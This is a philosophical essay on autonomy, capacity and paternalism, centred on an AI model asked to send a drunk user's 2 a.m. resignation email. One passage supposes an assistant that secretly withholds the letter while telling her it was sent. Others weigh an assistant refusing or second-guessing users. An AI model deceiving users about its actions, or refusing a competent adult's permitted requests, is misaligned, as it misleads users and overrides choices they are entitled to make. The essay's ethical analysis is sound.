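# Local and global autonomy: when a competent adult is momentarily impaired

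## Competent adults in passing states of impairment

Autonomy means self-government. A person has global autonomy when she forms her own aims and runs her affairs by them over an extended period. Local autonomy concerns one particular choice at one time. The two usually go together, but they diverge when a generally competent adult makes a decision while drunk, panicked, in pain or short of sleep. This matters most when somebody else has to act on that decision. Surgeons, lenders and friends holding the car keys have long faced this problem, and AI assistants that send messages and spend money for their users now face it too.

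### The resignation letter

A woman has worked for the same company for eleven years. She pays her bills, keeps her promises and has no history of rash decisions. One afternoon she argues with her manager. She drinks through the evening, and at 2 a.m. she tells an AI assistant with access to her email to write her resignation and send it to him immediately. The assistant can do this in seconds. If it does, her manager will find the letter at eight, and whether she keeps her job will then depend partly on him.

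She might instead have drunk nothing, but a colleague's late message has convinced her that the company will dismiss her in the morning. Her heart is pounding and she wants to leave first. Or she might be sober and fairly calm, but have been awake for thirty hours finishing the quarterly accounts. Her words to the assistant could be identical in all three cases.

If she were just as drunk at the same hour but asked the assistant to order noodles, hardly anyone would want it to hesitate. So the alcohol alone cannot be what makes the letter troubling.

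Existing products can already do what she asks. Anthropic's assistant Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, as 9to5Google reported; it asks for approval by default, but the user can switch that off. ChatGPT users became able to send email from inside the chat in June 2026, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web* (2026). An approval step lets the user catch the assistant's mistakes, such as a wrong address or a clumsy sentence. It does less about the user's own impairment, since someone who asks for a draft at 2:00 and approves it at 2:01 is still in the same condition.

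### Whose choice it is, and why that earns deference

Philosophers usually set two kinds of conditions for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups them as competency, which covers rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means roughly that the desires that move a person are her own. Drink could interfere with either. It might stop the woman from considering the later consequences of her choice, or it might prompt a desire that she would disown the next morning.

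The same entry illustrates the local and global uses with addicted smokers. They are autonomous people in general, yet on some views they cannot control their behaviour in this one activity. The woman at 2 a.m. differs from the smoker in an instructive way. His difficulty concerns a single activity and may last for decades, whereas hers may touch almost anything she decides tonight and will be gone by lunchtime. Both remain self-governing people by any ordinary standard. (Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy belongs in the first place to choices or to lives.)

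That ordinary standard is deliberately low. Basic autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself, and any plausible account has to grant it to most adults. Perhaps very few people achieve ideal autonomy, a life free of all self-distorting influence. If people had to be ideally autonomous to expect others to act on their requests, almost nobody could expect it, even when sober.

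Deference is acting on a person's request because it is hers, without first judging whether it is wise. An assistant that sends the letter because it has concluded that the job is bad for her has agreed with her rather than deferred to her. Deference requires carrying out her choices even when the assistant thinks they are mistaken. It has limits, since few people would defer to an autonomous decision to embezzle, but they don't apply here because any harm from resigning would fall mainly on the woman herself.

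It is also possible to respect a person without respecting one of her choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* gives the example of a brainwashing victim. Others still owe him basic moral respect, so they may not harm him or lie to him, but many would say they owe no special respect to the demands he makes while brainwashed. Similarly, a friend can doubt the 2 a.m. message without thinking any less of the woman who wrote it.

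One influential account of why choices deserve special respect goes back to work by the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarises it, a decision deserves protection from interference when it is rooted in the person's values and commitments, even if others would have decided differently, and has a weaker claim when it conflicts with them. On this account, a good deal depends on the woman's settled disposition, meaning the values and preferences she holds stably over time and endorses when calm and clear-headed. The letter may express that disposition if she has wanted to leave for a year, but it may not if she loves the work and is furious about one afternoon. The assistant cannot tell which is the case from her request, since the wording is the same in both.

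A choice is voluntary to the extent that it is the person's own, free of compulsion, ignorance and distorting conditions. One glass of wine reduces voluntariness less than six, and nervousness reduces it less than panic, so a choice can be less than fully voluntary without being involuntary. This leaves open how voluntary a choice must be before others should act on it. On one well-known view, that depends on how much harm the choice risks.

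### Soft and hard paternalism

To act paternalistically is to treat someone in a certain way for her own good, whatever she thinks about it. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the two main versions in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalists hold that we may sometimes protect people even from their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalists allow interference only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. In the usual illustration, which comes from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soft paternalist would stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the danger.

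Feinberg's own example is very close to the resignation letter. A man who is drunk and badly informed agrees to another's dangerous proposal. There is reason to suspect that he would choose differently if he were sober and knew the facts, so a soft paternalist may delay the transaction until his real choice is clear. When he agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, the soft paternalist no longer has grounds to intervene. Anyone who still wants to stop him must openly adopt hard paternalism, the view that his voluntary choice does not settle the matter.

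The example's distinction also applies to the letter. Two people might both tell the assistant at 2 a.m. to wait, but for different reasons. One wants to know whether the woman means it, and will help her send the letter at nine if she does. The other thinks she would be foolish to leave in any state, and will look for a new reason to delay once she is sober.

Feinberg's account does not transfer exactly, because he was asking what the criminal law may forbid. An assistant that declines to send the woman's letter does not threaten her with punishment, and she can still send it herself. But paternalism does not require coercion. Feinberg borrows a case from Bernard Gert and Charles Culver in which a doctor tells a dying mother that her son is doing well, knowing that he is dead. An assistant that secretly held back the letter and told the woman it had been sent would be paternalistic in the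 same way. One that told her it was holding the letter back, and left her free to send it, would interfere with her much less.

### Capacity as the law defines it

Decision-making capacity is a more practical notion than autonomy. It is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate that decision, at the time it is made. This definition follows the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions on behalf of people in England and Wales who cannot make their own. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the relevant time, she cannot make the decision because of a permanent or temporary impairment of, or disturbance in, the working of her mind or brain. She is presumed to have capacity unless someone shows that she more likely than not lacks it, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to show this.

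The government's Explanatory Notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* stress that the test concerns a particular matter at a particular time, not a theoretical ability to make decisions in general. So the woman could lack capacity for some decisions tonight, despite eleven years of good management, and still have it for others. She might be able to choose her supper but unable to weigh the loss of her salary.

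The Mental Capacity Act covers passing states. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the statutory guidance for people who apply the Act, lists drunkenness, the symptoms of alcohol or drug use, severe pain, and distress after a death or shock among its examples of conditions that may affect capacity. It does not list lack of sleep, though it does include conditions that cause confusion or drowsiness. The guidance is old, and 39 Essex Chambers (2025), a set of barristers, noted in November 2025 that it had not been updated since its publication.

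Capacity and voluntariness are easily confused, but a person can have capacity and still act with little voluntariness. The woman may know what a resignation is, keep the facts in mind, list the arguments on both sides and type a clear instruction, even though her decision is mostly the result of anger and wine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the gap arose because doctors and lawyers needed a workable way to tell which patients could consent to treatment. They developed one largely without philosophical theories of autonomy, which were too abstract for the purpose and would have disqualified too many people. Whether a competent decision is also an autonomous one therefore remains open. Capacity is also a yes-or-no judgment, because somebody must have the final say over the treatment, whereas voluntariness is a matter of degree.

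### Three questions about one request

People who argue about the letter tend to answer several questions at once. It helps to take them apart:

1. Is the person impaired?
2. Did the impairment produce this request?
3. What may the recipient do about it?

Whether the woman is impaired is a question of fact about her present state, and appearances can mislead. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* describes Tom, a man with cerebral palsy who has slurred speech and sometimes falls. After he falls in a supermarket, the staff call an ambulance, although he says he is fine. The crew don't infer incapacity from his speech; they talk to him and find that he can decide about his own care. Inferring impairment from the choice itself is no safer. Someone who concludes that the writer must be drunk because resigning at 2 a.m. seems stupid has based the finding of impairment on disapproval of the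 decision.

A drunk person may ask for something she would also have asked for sober, as with the noodles, which she would probably have wanted anyway. In a harder case, the woman wrote her letter sober in March but lacked the nerve to send it, and tonight the wine gives her the nerve. The wine has then affected the timing of her request and perhaps nothing else. The statutory test addresses only part of this problem. Under the Act, the impairment must cause an inability to decide, which is different from whether she would have made the same request without the drink. The two can have different answers, because a person too drunk to weigh anything may still ask for exactly what she settled on months ago.

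Neither finding settles what the recipient may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the descriptive use of "capacity" from the prescriptive one with the example of a psychiatrist who testifies to a person's abilities and a judge who decides what practical effect to give the testimony. Even after a firm finding of incapacity, doctors who could lawfully impose a treatment may have good reason not to, because it will fail without the patient's cooperation or damage her trust in them, and what she wants now still counts. Someone acting under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* must consider whether a less restrictive course would do as well, and whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity. Some responses need no finding at all, as when an assistant asks "Shall I send this now, or at nine?" without having decided that anyone is drunk.

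### Why lasting incapacity is a different problem

Much of the writing on incapacity concerns people who will not recover, such as patients with advanced dementia. Someone else, usually a relative or an appointed surrogate, has to decide for them, and it is hard to know what should guide that person. The patient may have written instructions years earlier that no longer fit what she now enjoys or fears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the ability to make treatment decisions. She holds that carers should help them pursue those present values rather than fall back on the old instructions.

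The woman with the letter needs no surrogate because in a few hours she can speak for herself with undisputed authority. She will also have to live with whatever happened in the meantime. Waiting is therefore an option for her, unlike for a patient whose condition will only get worse. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* suggests delaying a decision, where possible, until the person can make it. But she lacks some of the safeguards that surround lasting incapacity. Nobody has examined her, no court has appointed anyone to act for her, and her family is asleep. Whoever receives the message has to judge alone and quickly.

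Some conditions fall between passing and lasting impairment. A person with bipolar disorder may be unable to manage money during a manic phase but perfectly able to at other times. Because the episodes recur, she has reason to plan for the next one, and people around her can learn to recognise it. A single bad night after a row at work gives no one the chance to prepare in this way.

### Talking and acting

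An assistant without access to her email could only write the letter. She would still have to open her mailbox, paste in the text, find the address and press send. These steps are easy, but they take a minute or two, and she might stop at any of them. People find an assistant that can send the letter useful because it removes these steps. But this also removes her chances to stop, though nobody decided that those chances had no value.

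Access also affects how easily a mistake can be undone. If a chatbot gives a drunk user poor career advice, it can correct the advice in its next reply, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. But once her manager has read a resignation the chatbot sent for her, any correction has to go through him. Some purchases can be returned and others are final, and a deleted file may or may not have a backup. An assistant asked to act has to consider both the user's state and whether the action could still be undone in the morning.

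An assistant can also wrong a user by holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a serious moral failure to treat a capable person as incapable, because this takes away her power to direct her own life. It also counts it as a failure to leave someone who cannot decide unprotected. An assistant that sends every letter will sometimes fail to protect such a person, while one that questions every late message will treat capable people as incapable, mostly users who are sober, work nights and know what they want.

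## Whether autonomy belongs to single choices or to whole lives

The woman was running her own life at six in the evening and will be running it again by lunchtime tomorrow. Whether she is autonomous at 2 a.m. depends on whether autonomy is a feature of a person's life or of single choices. If it is a feature of her life, a few hours of drinking can hardly remove it, but if it is a feature of single choices, she may have made dozens of autonomous choices today and then one that fell short.

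### The case for whole lives

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a global view of autonomy in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He held that calling people autonomous is a judgment about their whole way of living, which requires looking at a long stretch of their lives. As Jonathan Pugh reports in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020), Dworkin appealed to the intuition that it is odd to say that people switch in and out of autonomy over short periods.

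Dworkin's definition gives the intuition some support. He took autonomy to be a second-order capacity, as Knutzen (2020) explains in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*. It is the ability to reflect critically on first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as resign, and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. People keep their capacities while they are not using them. A sleeping pianist, for example, still has the ability to play the piano.

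Dworkin had earlier held, in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped that requirement and asked only that she be able to raise the question of whether she identifies with them. The earlier requirement can be applied to each motive, and the woman's anger might fail it tonight, whereas the ability to raise that question usually lasts for decades.

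But "capacity" can mean two things. Knutzen, writing about the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, distinguishes a competence that is stable across situations from the ability to use it on a particular occasion. Six glasses of wine could leave the woman's competence intact but stop her from using it until morning. Dworkin's intuition fits the stable competence well, but it gives no reason to ignore the ability to use that competence, which comes and goes.

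On Dworkin's view, the woman is an autonomous person throughout the night. If something is wrong with her letter, we have to describe the fault in other terms, for instance by calling the letter insufficiently voluntary.

Marina Oshana also treats autonomy as global, but she focuses on a person's position among other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the philosophers who require substantive independence, which means that others must not constrain a person as she forms her desires and plans. On this view, someone who lives under such constraint lacks autonomy even if she freely chose the arrangement. An evening of drinking wine would not affect her autonomy, but a domineering employer might, and so might an assistant that habitually decided which of her letters to send. Critics object that the requirement contains an unstated judgment about which ways of living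 are acceptable, because it implies that a woman who freely enters a strict convent stops being autonomous due to the kind of life she chose.

### The case for single choices

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is a standard textbook, treat autonomy mainly as a property of choices. They point out that autonomous people sometimes fail to govern themselves in a particular choice, and that people who generally cannot decide autonomously sometimes do. Judging each choice by whether the person is generally autonomous would therefore get both cases wrong.

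On their account, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine what she does. The woman types her instruction on purpose and knows what a resignation is, so the difficulty lies in the third condition. Beauchamp and Childress count some internal influences as controlling, including debilitating disease, psychiatric disorders and drug addiction. Wine is also an internal influence, but it is not among their examples. Pugh objects that a list of examples does not explain what makes an influence controlling, so it offers little help with cases it leaves out.

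The philosopher Rebecca Walker argues in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* (2008) that the usual account of autonomy classifies the wrong actions as non-autonomous. As Pugh relates her argument, some of the clearest examples of autonomous choice are tightly controlled, because love or a moral commitment leaves the person no real alternative. Autonomy depends instead on where the control comes from. Walker also describes a woman, Desiree, who suddenly desires cosmetic surgery although she firmly believes that it is immoral and that women should be accepted as they are. Desiree is not ill or addicted, yet she does not seem to be governing herself.

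The resignation letter may be like Desiree's surgery. If the woman loves her work and believes that nobody should leave a job in anger, the letter conflicts with her own convictions, however clearly she typed it. If she has no such convictions, the comparison fails. Even under a theory of single choices, then, judging a choice requires considering more than the choice itself, including at least the values the person brings to it.

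### Autonomy at both levels

Several philosophers accept both notions. Diana Meyers calls them episodic and programmatic autonomy. John Christman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, allows both uses of the word. He also defends a historical view, on which a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her desires. Knutzen mentions one test of this kind, which is whether she would disavow the desire if she became aware of its source. The woman could apply this test to tonight's wish to resign, but the same six glasses could impair her answer.

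Pugh replies to each of the one-level views. Unlike Dworkin, he does not find short-term switches in autonomy odd. A doctor might inform a patient properly about one procedure and badly about another soon afterwards, and the patient would then consent autonomously to the first but not to the second. A defender of Dworkin could say that drunkenness is different because it changes the person choosing, not just the information they have. Still, people ordinarily talk as though drink can cause such a switch, as when they say "I wasn't myself last night" without suggesting that they had stopped being self-governing adults.

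Pugh argues that Beauchamp and Childress's examples show only that a person can be autonomous at one level and not at the other. Someone who fails to govern herself in one choice can still be globally autonomous. He therefore treats autonomy as belonging to persons, who can be autonomous or not "with respect to" particular decisions. In those terms, the woman is an autonomous person who may not be autonomous with respect to this letter.

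### Why a life is not the sum of its choices

Pugh argues that a life is not globally autonomous simply because it contains enough locally autonomous choices. In Pugh's example, someone values a healthy way of life and also wants to become a gourmand, but she keeps changing her mind about which should come first. Each decision may be fully her own, but together they keep her from achieving either goal, because every month of rich dinners undoes a month of careful eating, and vice versa.

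On Pugh's account, a person has global autonomy when she lives by long-term plans that she has chosen and that guide her smaller decisions. Plans about career and family are often central to her sense of who she is, while a plan to finish a television series usually isn't. Her plans can change, but she needs some stability to pursue anything that takes years.

A defender of the sum could reply that choices should not count equally, and that the gourmand has never really made the one large choice that matters, between the two ways of living. Anyone who replies this way concedes most of Pugh's point, since the weight of a choice then depends on its place in the life. The example also shows that impairment is not the only threat to a life plan. If the woman resigned every spring and asked for her job back every summer, sober each time, her career would suffer badly, but nobody could object to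 any one letter on the ground that she was too impaired to write it.

Pugh adds that a person stays globally autonomous through a significant change of plan only if she is locally autonomous in deciding to make it. Whether she orders noodles autonomously hardly matters to her life, because the order changes no plan, but resigning after eleven years does change one, so the condition applies to the letter. For decisions of this kind, the supposed conflict between local and global autonomy partly disappears, because she needs the first to keep the second.

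### Giving up a choice for the sake of a plan

The levels can also conflict, and Pugh thinks that global autonomy should then sometimes win. Patients often tell a doctor to "do what you think would be best". A patient may not trust herself to weigh complicated information, and may believe that the doctor is more likely to reach the decision her own values support. Pugh regards her request as an expression of autonomy rather than a surrender of it. (The same thought lies behind asking others in advance to overrule one's later wishes.)

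Mikhail Valdman takes the idea further in a thought experiment that Pugh discusses. A committee of experts knows a person's goals and values and is better than she is at working out how to live by them. It never tries to change her values. Valdman thinks she should let it run her life, and concludes that governing oneself has little value in its own right. Pugh answers that the committee takes away only local autonomy, and that the committee's appeal comes from the value of global autonomy, which is living by one's own goals.

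He also doubts that the committee could achieve every goal on a person's behalf. Someone who wants to play her own interpretation of Rachmaninov's second concerto cannot have another person make the interpretive decisions for her. Pugh borrows the term "process goods" for aims like this, whose value lies partly in pursuing them oneself. Financial security is an outcome good, and most people would be just as pleased to reach it through an adviser. A career is probably a mix of the two. An assistant that kept the woman in her job by stopping her letters might protect her salary, but the career would be a little less her own achievement.

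When the goal is an outcome good, Pugh allows what he calls weak paternalism, interfering with the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends. His example is Fred, who wants to lose weight but buys unproven products online and refuses to exercise. Grant is also overweight, but he values good food above his health and accepts the risks, so weak paternalism does not justify interfering with him. Soft paternalism depends instead on whether a choice is voluntary enough. Fred may be sober, informed and under no pressure, so Pugh's principle would permit some interference that a soft paternalist rules out.

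He limits it severely. The interference must not infringe a right the person has kept, such as the right to refuse a medical procedure, and whoever interferes must know her goals. The second condition is hard even for friends to meet. An assistant that has handled the woman's calendar for six months may know that she works late without knowing whether she wants to be in the same job in five years.

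### Does the letter inherit her authority?

Suppose everyone agrees that the woman is globally autonomous. Her request might have authority simply because she made it, or only if it meets some further condition.

Much of moral theory supports inheritance. *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common view that respecting persons means respecting the exercise of their capacity for autonomy, and that they have a general right to act on their own judgment. Joel Feinberg compared the autonomous adult to a sovereign nation, which does not lose its sovereignty by passing a foolish law. Knutzen separates this kind of respect from the esteem people earn by choosing well. If the woman's colleagues think less of her because of the letter, that does not take away her right to send it.

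However, the wording of the Routledge entry could support the other side. It describes the exercise of the capacity as deserving respect, and a very drunk person may not be exercising it. Knutzen also observes that sovereignty is not absolute even between nations, and he defends only a strong presumption against interfering with competent adults for their own good.

A global view of autonomy does not by itself settle whether the assistant should send the letter, because two people who hold that view can disagree. One may reason that the woman has run her life well for years, so respecting her means doing as she asks. The other may reason that she has spent those years building a career, so respecting her means not helping her wreck it in one night. The second person can appeal to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose *Autonomy and the Demented Self* starts from the familiar idea that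 adults of normal competence have a right to autonomy. In a passage that Pugh quotes, Dworkin ties the value of that right to shaping a life according to a coherent sense of character, and he considers each decision's place in that life as a whole.

A presumption handles this better than either extreme. The woman's request inherits authority from her standing as a competent adult, so she owes nobody a justification for the noodles, or even for the letter. The request can lose that authority through a local failure, but anyone who wants to withhold deference has to point to something wrong with this particular choice. The Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity works in a similar way.

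### Whether interference offends autonomy or dignity

In *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness* (2011), the physician and ethicist Y. Michael Barilan asks what is wrong with forcibly stopping a competent person's non-autonomous act. He calls a competent person's failure to act autonomously "botched autonomy". The term covers both the occasional lapses of people who generally govern themselves and the lives of competent people who hardly do so at all. If the woman has failed tonight, hers is an occasional lapse.

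Barilan argues that we cannot respect a person's autonomy by respecting acts that come from her neglect of it. Yet most of us are reluctant to coerce competent people even when they act with no pretence of reason. He explains this reluctance by appealing to human dignity, which force, manipulation and deceit insult. Competence is part of that dignity because it leaves a person able to reform herself or act morally at any moment.

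Barilan's example is a drunk alcoholic lying in the street. Passers-by may pick him up once or twice, keep him from the bottle and look after him. Once it is clear that he is competent and freely leads this life, they may not use his stupor to wash him and dry him out against his will. Barilan accepts that the benefit of a single intervention may outweigh the insult, but he does not accept this for continuing coercion.

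Barilan is right about one sense of autonomy, since stopping a letter that is not a self-governed choice does not frustrate a self-governed choice. But autonomy can also mean a right. Christman's 1988 survey *Constructing the Inner Citadel* describes parents who violate a person's autonomy in this sense by treating her as if she could not reflect adequately on her desires and tastes, even though they do not prevent her from doing so. Somebody who locked the woman out of her email could wrong her in the same way, whatever the quality of her decision tonight. Much of Barilan's disagreement with ordinary medical ethics is therefore about what to call each wrong. The practical risk is that people will hear "it wasn't an autonomous act" as permission to interfere, which he does not intend. He urges particular humility in judging people who otherwise govern themselves, and an interferer who has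 misjudged the letter will have overridden an autonomous choice.

Barilan's distinction between leaving people alone and helping them matters more for the assistant. He holds that we have some duty to help with other people's autonomous projects, but none to help with botched choices, and even a duty not to. On this view, declining to send the letter is quite different from blocking it. That seems right if the woman wakes a neighbour at 2 a.m. to drive her to the office, since he would lose sleep and has his own view of the errand. But an assistant gives up nothing by sending an email, and its user may rely on it for all her correspondence. If she cannot easily send the letter another way, for example because of a disability, the assistant's refusal comes close to blocking her.

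### The appeal to a true self

Isaiah Berlin warned in "Two Concepts of Liberty" that once people divide a person into a true self and an apparent one, they can ignore or bully the actual person while claiming to carry out her real wishes. An employer who wanted to keep the woman could say that her true self would never resign. Pugh, though less worried than Berlin, also fears that people will pass off their own ideas about a good life as concern for someone's global autonomy.

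It is also unclear which self is the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's reflective judgments about themselves are often rationalisations or self-deception, no more authentic than the desires they judge. The calm woman who tells herself every morning that the job is fine may be deceiving herself.

Part of the reply is Pugh's restriction to the person's own goals, which protects Grant and his dinners, but there is a better reply for temporary states. It is enough that the woman will be better able to decide in the morning and that her answer then will stand, so someone who suggests waiting until nine does not have to say who she really is. She can correct them within hours, a chance Berlin's bully never gives the actual person.

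The reply is weaker if she wrote the letter in March and has been too frightened to send it since. Barilan treats a premeditated wish as a more reliable sign of autonomy than mere consent, and her wish to send the letter is premeditated even if she has been drinking tonight. By nine o'clock she will be sober and frightened again. Waiting therefore favors not sending the letter, because she would make the final decision in the state in which she has never managed to send it.

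## How impaired a choice must be before it loses its claim to deference

Anyone who withholds deference from a competent adult has to find a fault in the particular choice, but most choices have some fault. People accept jobs when they are tired and propose marriage when they are excited, and they would be indignant if others set those decisions aside. Whoever receives the 2 a.m. letter therefore needs to know how serious the fault has to be. In *Voluntariness and Assumptions of Risk*, a chapter of *Harm to Self*, Feinberg concluded that how voluntary a choice must be depends on what it puts at risk.

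### The perfectly voluntary choice

Feinberg places choices on a spectrum from involuntary to fully voluntary. A man acts involuntarily when he falls because someone pushed him, or when he sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt. Most harmful choices lie somewhere between the two ends, so it is hard to decide how voluntary a choice must be before others have to leave it alone.

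Feinberg found two standards of voluntariness in Aristotle, one too low for deciding when to defer to a choice and the other too high. Under the lower standard, an act is voluntary unless compulsion or ignorance of the circumstances produced it, so even drunkards and men in a rage can act voluntarily. This suited Aristotle's purpose of assigning praise and blame, but a soft paternalist who used it could protect almost nobody. The higher standard, "deliberate choice", requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed reasoning. Feinberg used it in a 1971 paper but gave it up because so few acts meet it that a soft paternalist would interfere nearly as often as a hard one.

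On page 115 he sets out what a choice would need in order to be perfectly voluntary. The chooser must be competent. She must not choose under coercion, through subtle manipulation such as hypnotic suggestion, or because of ignorance or a mistaken belief. Nor may she choose in circumstances that temporarily distort her judgment, and here Feinberg lists:

- impulse
- fatigue
- excessive nervousness, agitation or excitement
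- a powerful passion such as rage, or a gripping mood such as depression
- mind-numbing drugs, including alcohol
- pain, even a headache
- neurotic compulsion or obsession
- severe time pressure

The drunk woman's letter fails Feinberg's conditions on alcohol, anger and probably impulse. If she is panicking instead, it fails on agitation and on time pressure, since she believes she must act before morning. If she has been awake for thirty hours, it fails on fatigue. But failing some conditions cannot be enough to disqualify the letter, because hardly any choice meets them all. Feinberg expects his readers to recognise each condition as relevant to some purpose and to remember few choices of their own that met every one.

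The items also have exceptions. A little tiredness may calm someone's nerves and help her think more clearly, while a complete lack of nervousness can be dangerous when she needs to be alert. A person may voluntarily stop doing favours for someone who has wronged her, even if she decides in anger. Judges at a diving contest may also decide voluntarily, though they have only a minute. Feinberg concludes that each item matters in some contexts but not all, and that together they may describe an ideal with no application in the real world.

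Anger is an especially difficult case for anyone who wants to hold the letter back. If the manager insulted the woman that afternoon, her anger is partly a response to something he did. Refusing to count her decision until she is no longer angry would require her to judge the insult without minding it. But her anger might make the insult seem worse than it was, and at 2 a.m. it is hard for her to tell whether it does.

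### A standard that rises with the risk

Feinberg proposes a variable standard for deciding whether a choice is voluntary enough to deserve deference. The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm a choice risks, the more voluntary the choice must be. He offers this as a set of rules of thumb and warns that we may be unable, even in principle, to say how many units of voluntariness a choice has.

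The cases on page 118 illustrate this. Someone is about to put cherry jam on his toast, believing it is strawberry. A friend might mention the mistake but should not seize the jar. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. In another case, a very drunk man is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he thinks is deep and warm. He will be cold and surprised, but that does not justify holding him back by force. If he is about to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, a bystander has a duty to question him carefully before letting him go ahead. The man is equally drunk in both cases, and badly mistaken about the pond, but only the danger of drowning justifies stopping him.

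Feinberg gives the example of a drunkard who chooses a ham sandwich for lunch. He says that even a substantially nonvoluntary choice deserves protection unless there is reason to think it dangerous. A soft paternalist has no general interest in reducing the number of nonvoluntary acts.

Irrevocability is a separate consideration from gravity because it removes the chance to correct an error. If others wrongly allow a choice with repairable effects, they can help to repair the damage. A choice can also be irrevocable without doing grave harm. All deaths are equally final, but death may do little harm to an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness. Feinberg would accept a less voluntary decision to die from such a patient than from a depressed young person, though he would not lower the standard very far in either case because death is final.

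The resignation letter falls somewhere between the sandwich and the stream in how voluntary it must be to deserve deference. The woman could lose her salary and a position that took eleven years to reach, and she could undo this only if her manager agreed. If the company let staff withdraw a resignation within a week, the letter would not have to be as voluntary, and the assistant would have less reason to hesitate, even though she was just as drunk.

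### When the state is part of the reason

A severe headache can make a person's consent to a complicated contract less than fully voluntary, but it would be absurd to say the same of his decision to take an aspirin. Feinberg uses this case to argue that we sometimes have to judge a choice against the chooser's actual circumstances instead of imagining him in normal health.

Feinberg's more serious example is a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut the sentence to ten years if he spends twelve months as the subject of a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with someone outside prison, he has little real choice, because the prospect of forty more years inside puts almost as much pressure on him as a gunman's threat. But if we take prison life as the background, his agreement can be voluntary, as long as nobody has drugged his food, threatened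 him with solitary confinement or lied to him about the danger. Feinberg says the purpose of the inquiry determines which background to use. That is probably right, but it gives the person making the inquiry a good deal of freedom.

The headache case helps in judging some requests to an assistant. If the woman has been awake for thirty hours and asks it to cancel her eight o'clock meeting so that she can sleep, her exhaustion is a good reason for the request, and nobody should tell her to wait until she is rested to decide. The resignation is harder to judge because she may be resigning from a job that keeps her awake for thirty hours at a time. If so, her exhaustion is evidence about the job even though it also impairs her judgment of it. After sleeping, she will think more clearly but may remember less vividly what working on the quarter's accounts was like.

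### Choosing in a state and choosing because of it

Aristotle distinguished people who act in ignorance from people who act by reason of it. Someone acts in ignorance if he lacks a fact that would have made no difference to him. Feinberg's example of acting by reason of ignorance is an inventor who straps iron wings to his arms and prepares to jump off a tall building. He is willing to jump only because he believes the wings will work.

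The same distinction applies to drink, panic and fatigue. A person who orders her usual noodles while drunk is probably not ordering them because she is drunk. Feinberg says that if we give less weight to a choice made in ignorance that would have been the same with full knowledge, we do so only because we cannot be sure that the ignorance made no difference. By the same reasoning, six glasses of wine lower our confidence in the letter because it may have been written because of the wine. Evidence that it was not, such as a draft dated March, should restore that confidence even though the writer is still drunk.

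The draft does not settle everything, because without the wine she would have left it unsent again tonight. But if fear would have stopped her from sending it, asking what she would have done sober gives the wrong answer.

A better test here is whether the choice faithfully expresses the person's settled values and preferences, which Feinberg suggests is the crux of voluntariness in most contexts (p. 117). By this test, a woman's decision to send a letter she has wanted to send since March can be her own, whatever finally gave her the courage.

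People sometimes choose to act out of character for a purpose they have at the time. A careful saver who spends a month's pay on one dinner may know exactly what she is doing and want, for once, to be someone who does such things. An uncharacteristic choice is therefore a reason to look for a cause such as drink or panic, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

An impulsive choice can still be true to the person who makes it. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) describes a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy, windy road. He may be acting entirely in character, and he may stand by the decision even if it turns out badly. Feinberg agrees that some people prefer spontaneity and risk to prudence and have long since chosen to live with little deliberation. So a drunken resignation has a stronger claim to deference if it comes from someone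 who has quit four jobs on a whim and enjoyed telling the story each time than if it comes from a woman with no history of rash decisions. It is uncomfortable to give the reckless person more deference for the same letter, but this follows from caring more about whose choice it is than about how good it is.

Later regret cannot replace the test of whether a choice was voluntary enough. Arneson points out that a young person may start smoking because it suits her self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. Her choice can still be voluntary enough, since voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice when she makes it. The woman's regret in the morning would matter only as evidence that the wine, rather than her own values, had produced the letter. If, five years later, she regretted resigning because the new job had turned out to be dull, her regret would not be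 evidence of how voluntary the choice had been.

### Presuming that a choice is not voluntary

Sometimes the act itself is reason to suspect that a choice isn't voluntary. A policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an axe may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would do that voluntarily. Feinberg calls this the presumption of nonvoluntariness. It applies to acts that people rarely choose voluntarily and relatively often do by mistake or in a disturbed state, such as seasoning eggs with arsenic or, in Mill's example, crossing an unsafe bridge.

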